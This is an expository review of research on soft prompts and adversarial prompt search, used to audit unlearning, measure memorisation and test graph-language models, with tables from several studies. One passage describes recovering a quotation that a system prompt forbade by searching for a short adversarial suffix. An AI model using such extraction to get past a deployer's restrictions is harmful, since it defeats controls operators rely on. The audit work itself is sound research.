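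Even a fact stored in the weights may be hard to elicit. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact, which requires the model to reproduce it in at least one context, from knowing it, which requires the model to answer correctly however the question is phrased. A tuned prompt is a single context, so it can show at most that the model encodes a fact, and only if the prompt doesn't supply the answer. Conversely, *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than the best single prompt reveals.

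### The case for soft prompts in unlearning audits

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as a person's private details. Retraining without the data achieves this but is impractical for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the result. Ordinary questions are too lenient a test of whether the information is gone, since *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that a model can score well on them while adversarial prompts still recover the information.

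In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) proposed soft prompts as a stricter test of whether knowledge has been deleted from a model. Anyone with the model's weights can give it any input vectors, so deletion should hold whichever vectors they try. If a thorough search for soft prompts fails to recover the knowledge, typed prompts of the same length will probably fail too.

They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Of 55 questions about the novels, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. They then tuned soft vectors to make the unlearned model begin its reply with an affirmative phrase that did not contain the answer. A single prompt shared by all the questions gave the best result, 30.9%. A prompt tuned on a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest.

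The loss never included the answers, so the prompt could not learn them directly. This makes the result much better evidence than most, but the comparison with the original model is unfair. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if the right answer appeared at least once in several attempts, while the original model had only one. With 100 sampled replies per question and no soft prompt, the unlearned model answered 27.8% of the questions. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter would also get some answers right by chance in that many attempts, and the main results do not include such a model as a control.

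The second benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 invented authors, so models released before it cannot know the answers. Researchers first teach a model these facts and then try to remove some of them. Soft prompts raised the unlearned model's score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from below 0.3 to about 0.5. A reply can raise this score by matching the form of the correct answer as well as its facts. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, give an example in which the correct answer is that an author's father is a real estate agent and her mother a doctor. Their unlearned model answered that the father was an environmental scientist and the mother an architect. Both professions are wrong, but the reply contains 8 of the 14 words (57%) in the correct answer.

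### Eliciting answers from a model that never had them

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as released, after training on TOFU, and after unlearning a tenth of that dataset. They tried seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses training to make the correct answers less probable, and refusal training, which teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know.

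For every question, they placed soft vectors after the text and tuned them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model give the correct answer. If this failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. The table gives the average number needed over five runs per question:

| State of the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
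| Unlearned: refusal training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned: gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned: knowledge distillation | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned: negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned: NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| Unlearned: NPO with knowledge distillation | 3.23 | 3.24 |

About three vectors were enough in every case, including for the models that had never seen the invented authors. Llama 2 is the cleaner control because it came out before TOFU. Llama 3 came out afterwards, so its training data might include the text.

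None of the differences between models was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so some models may still have been easier to steer than others. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer, so the number of vectors needed depends heavily on the step limit. A finer measure, such as the number of steps needed, might distinguish the models. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell vectors found on the untrained model from those found on the trained one. It learned its training examples but could not reliably classify vectors from unlearned models.

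The Harry Potter part of the study is less informative. The unlearned Llama 2 needed between 4.1 and 6.5 vectors on average, depending on the prompt format, and an ordinary Llama 3 needed 5.6. Llama 3 is not a valid control, since its training data very probably included text about Harry Potter. Soft prompts were also unnecessary for showing that the unlearning had failed, because in the chat format the unlearned model output all the supposedly forgotten information when the researchers reworded the questions by hand.

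In a last test, they used strings that no model could know, made of characters drawn at random from the 94 printable ones on a keyboard. They tuned soft vectors, the model's only input, until it produced the string. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 150 random tokens, but the experiment counted characters.) Some runs failed and had to be restarted, but never more than ten times for one string.

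A random character from this set carries log₂ 94, or 6.55 bits, so 150 of them carry 983 bits. A profession chosen from a million possibilities carries about 20 bits. One vector can therefore hold far more information than a typical fact contains, and experiments that compressed whole passages into a vector found the same. The surjectivity theorem also holds for random weights, which is another reason for caution in treating a tuned prompt's output as evidence of what the model knows.

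### When elicitation is evidence of knowledge

Eliciting a fact with a tuned prompt is evidence that the model knows it only to the extent that tuning succeeds more often on models that hold the fact than on models that don't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model still holds a fact. If soft prompts elicit the fact from every model, whether or not the model holds it, success leaves the probability at 50%. If they elicit it from 80% of the models that hold it and 5% of those that don't, success raises the probability to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%.

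Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are unsuitable for auditing unlearning in general, but their experiments support this only for prompts tuned on the answer itself. Schwinn and colleagues did not tune their prompts on the answer, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The 28.6% on unseen questions is still unexplained, and explaining it would require running the same search on a model that never had the information.

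For a real deletion request, such a control is hard to get because it requires a model trained on everything except the deleted data. The choice of comparison questions also matters. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies a related test, which guesses from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and people often take this as a sign that the model has forgotten the record. In one of the paper's settings, however, the reference score was 0.257 with the benchmark's own comparison records and 0.523 with records from the same pool as the deleted ones. A score near chance therefore means little unless the score of a model trained without the data is known.

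Held-out questions, which the search did not use, rule out a prompt that merely contains the answers, but not one that has learned what such answers usually look like. The prompts for BERT with random weights got 19.9% of held-out facts right, so an audit needs both held-out questions and a control model.

A third safeguard is to limit how much information the prompt can carry. Suppose an auditor uses one prompt for 100 questions, and each answer is an independent random choice from about a million possibilities. Each answer then contains about 20 bits, and all 100 contain 2,000. A hard prompt of ten tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 150 bits, enough to specify seven answers. If a model knows none of the answers, the probability that any such prompt elicits ten or more of them is less than 2%, because there are so few possible prompts. If the best prompt elicits 60, nearly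 all must come from the model. A single unrestricted soft vector for Llama 2 could hold 65,536 bits, enough to specify all 100 answers, so the same calculation couldn't show that the model knew any of them. Real answers are also less random than these, which is another reason to keep the control model.

The limit helps only if many questions share the prompt. With a separate prompt for each question, even one hard token may encode a short answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts might suit audits better because they are weaker, but do not test this.

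### Plain prompts and tuned prompts compared

A separate study with the same first author, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, compared several ways of questioning unlearned models. Two were in plain language. One told the model to follow instructions strictly, and the other showed it several questions and answers about the same subject. The tuned prompts, hard and soft, aimed only at an affirmative opening. The table gives the share of the correct answer's words that the reply contained in the right order, for four of the 34 unlearned models:

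| Forgotten subject and method | Before unlearning | Plain question | Instruction | Examples | Hard prompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.713 |
| 30 public figures, refusal training | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.399 | 0.664 |
| 30 public figures, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.405 | 0.437 |
| Two TOFU authors, gradient ascent | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.346 | 0.555 | 0.243 | 0.434 |

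After refusal training, a plain instruction fully restored the original score, so the model had learned to decline the questions but retained the answers. Gradient ascent on the same people did more damage, and in that case tuned prompts recovered more than plain ones. For the two TOFU authors, both kinds of tuned prompt produced worse answers than a plain question did, so optimising a prompt doesn't guarantee a stricter audit.

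A model can score well above zero here even when nearly all its answers are wrong. For Harry Potter, the researchers kept only questions that exactly one of the original and unlearned models had answered correctly. Since the original model scores 0.973 on them, the unlearned model must have got nearly all of them wrong, yet it still scores 0.568.

An auditor would do well to begin with paraphrases, examples and other languages. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model trained to forget Harry Potter answered correctly when they asked in Russian. The Russian questions didn't contain the answers, so the information must have been in the weights.

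### Memorisation as compression

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a limit on the prompt's information into their definition of memorisation. An older definition counts a text as memorised if any prompt makes the model produce it, but then an instruction to repeat the text would do. Another checks whether the model can continue the text from its beginning, which a developer can prevent with a simple instruction. Their own measure, the adversarial compression ratio, compares lengths:

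ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding.

A training text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to the length of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. The program searches for this prompt by running greedy coordinate gradient, starting with five random tokens. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and otherwise it adds five tokens. The search may miss shorter prompts, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

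For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public training data, 47% of a set of famous quotations had a ratio above 1, compared with 11% of their paraphrases, so the measure responds mostly to exact wording. Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data also had ratios above 1, and these were often stock phrases that appear in many articles. No sentences from news published after training exceeded 1, nor did any of 100 random token strings.

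The counting argument made the result for random strings almost certain in advance, whatever the model has stored. The news sentences are a better test because counting does not rule out short prompts for ordinary English. The search found no such prompts for them, either because none exist for the model or because the search missed them. Greedy coordinate gradient missed most of the prompts that Skapars and colleagues had planted, so a stronger search might compress unseen news as well. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with random search, which was slightly weaker, but repeating it with a stronger method would be more important.

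It is hard to hide memorized text from this measure by instructing the model not to output it. When the researchers asked Llama 2 for a famous quotation, adding the two tokens "Iron imper" made it produce a specific 16-word quotation. A system prompt that forbade famous quotations stopped this, but a new search found another short addition that worked. However, the ratio counts only the added tokens, even though the request for a famous quotation had already narrowed the choice.

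They also applied the measure to unlearning. They taught the small model Phi-1.5 the TOFU facts and then used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the unlearned answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. For Harry Potter, the share of texts that short prompts could elicit fell only from 57% to 50% after unlearning.

The main criticism is that a model can work out some texts without having memorised them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that neither eliciting a text nor limiting the prompt's length separates memorisation from generalisation. A short prompt asking for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may elicit all 31 digits because the model can calculate them. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, a request to count from 1 to 1,000, but set it aside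 because they are mainly interested in creative works.

Morris and colleagues do without a prompt search. They compare the probability that the model gives a text with the probability from a reference model, which stands for what one could predict from general patterns:

memorised bits = log₂ max(p_model, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference.

If the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻⁴⁵, the tested model has memorised 15 bits of it. If the reference model gives the text the higher probability, the measured memorisation is zero. Models trained on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, had a measured capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight.

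The result depends on the reference model. For real text, this was a larger model whose training data included everything the tested model had seen and much more. It has probably memorised famous quotations too, in which case the formula would count the tested model's memorisation of them as generalisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues object to probability-based measures because a developer can rescale the probabilities without changing the greedy output. Their own ratio is easier to explain to a court in a dispute over whether a model can reproduce a particular poem.

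Lawyers have begun to rely on extraction. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that a text can be extracted only if the model has memorised it. This is reasonable when a short, ordinary prompt produces a long passage from a book, but it is false as a general rule because soft prompts can extract random strings that the model has never seen. The same objection applies to using the sparsity of soft tokens as a sign of memorisation, a measure that the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) lists alongside the compression ratio. Interpreting that measure would require a control on unseen texts.

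### Prompts or fine-tuning to bring out a hidden ability

An evaluator may also want to know whether a model has an ability that ordinary prompts don't show. The usual alternative to a tuned prompt is fine-tuning on a few examples, which is generally stronger. With the full training data, AutoPrompt got BERT to classify 82.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 93.5% after fine-tuning. On a balanced test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT scored 55.4% with AutoPrompt and 84.0% after fine-tuning.

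Prompts can outperform fine-tuning when there is little data. With only ten examples of the sentence task, Shin and colleagues got better average results from prompts, and fine-tuning sometimes failed altogether. On two other tasks, one of them recognising paraphrases, their prompts did little better than chance, but they rightly did not conclude that BERT lacked the ability to do them.

Like prompt tuning, fine-tuning may teach a model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. Petrov and colleagues' small sorting model had learned only to sort in ascending order. Fine-tuning made it sort in descending order, which no tuned prefix could do. The random-weight controls can help separate teaching from revealing. Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat soft prompts by 1.1 percentage points on BERT-base and by 8.2 on ALBERT, a similar model. On random-weight copies, fine-tuning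 was 0.1 points behind for BERT-base and 4.2 points ahead for ALBERT. Part of its lead on ALBERT may therefore come from learning more from the training facts.

Tuning even a small prompt can produce correct answers that don't come from the model's pretraining. A soft prompt of five vectors for BERT-base has 3,840 adjustable numbers, while fine-tuning adjusts about 110 million, yet the two methods got practically the same share of facts right on a model with random weights. An evaluator who uses either method needs to compare the result with that of a model that lacks the ability and has been tuned in the same way.

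### Soft prompts as a baseline

Soft prompts are poor evidence of knowledge because they are powerful, but that power makes them useful as a baseline. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) used them to test graph-language models, which are meant to combine text with a network of links, such as citations between papers. In these models, a graph encoder turns the links into a few vectors, which the language model takes as input along with the text. The vectors are a soft prompt that varies with the graph.

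For the baseline, the researchers removed the encoder and tuned ten vectors that stayed the same for every input. Such vectors can teach the language model the task and the form of the answers, but they cannot describe a particular item's links. If the full model does no better on new items, the encoder has added nothing useful. The table gives the accuracy in sorting items into categories, with Llama 3 8B as the language model:

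| Dataset | Graph encoder with Llama 3 | Soft prompt with Llama 3 | Graph network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (products) | 76.1% | 74.3% | 93.1% |
| Photo (products) | 76.6% | 74.9% | 96.5% |
| History (books) | 85.9% | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| Arxiv (papers) | 75.5% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Cora (papers) | 86.7% | 28.7% | 87.3% |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 53.2% | 18.2% | 72.3% |

On the first four datasets, the soft prompt came within two percentage points of the full model. Without this baseline, 76% on Computers would have looked like a success for combining graph and text. The soft prompt did far worse on Cora and CiteSeer, which shows that the encoder matters there. On these two datasets, a simple classifier that used only the encoder's vectors did nearly as well as the full model, so the language model contributed little.

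Petkar and colleagues conclude that text alone is sufficient on the first four datasets. That conclusion is too strong for Computers and Photo, where a graph network without a language model scored about 20 points higher. The links contained useful information that the combined model failed to use.

They then built a benchmark that requires both sources, made up of about 54,000 questions on invented underground railway maps, such as finding the shortest route that uses only air-conditioned lines. The graph encoders still gave little or no advantage over soft prompts. The result held on maps about three times as large and when computer networks replaced the railways. All the models also received the map as text, so the language model could read the connections without the encoder. The encoders might be more useful on graphs too large to write out in the prompt.
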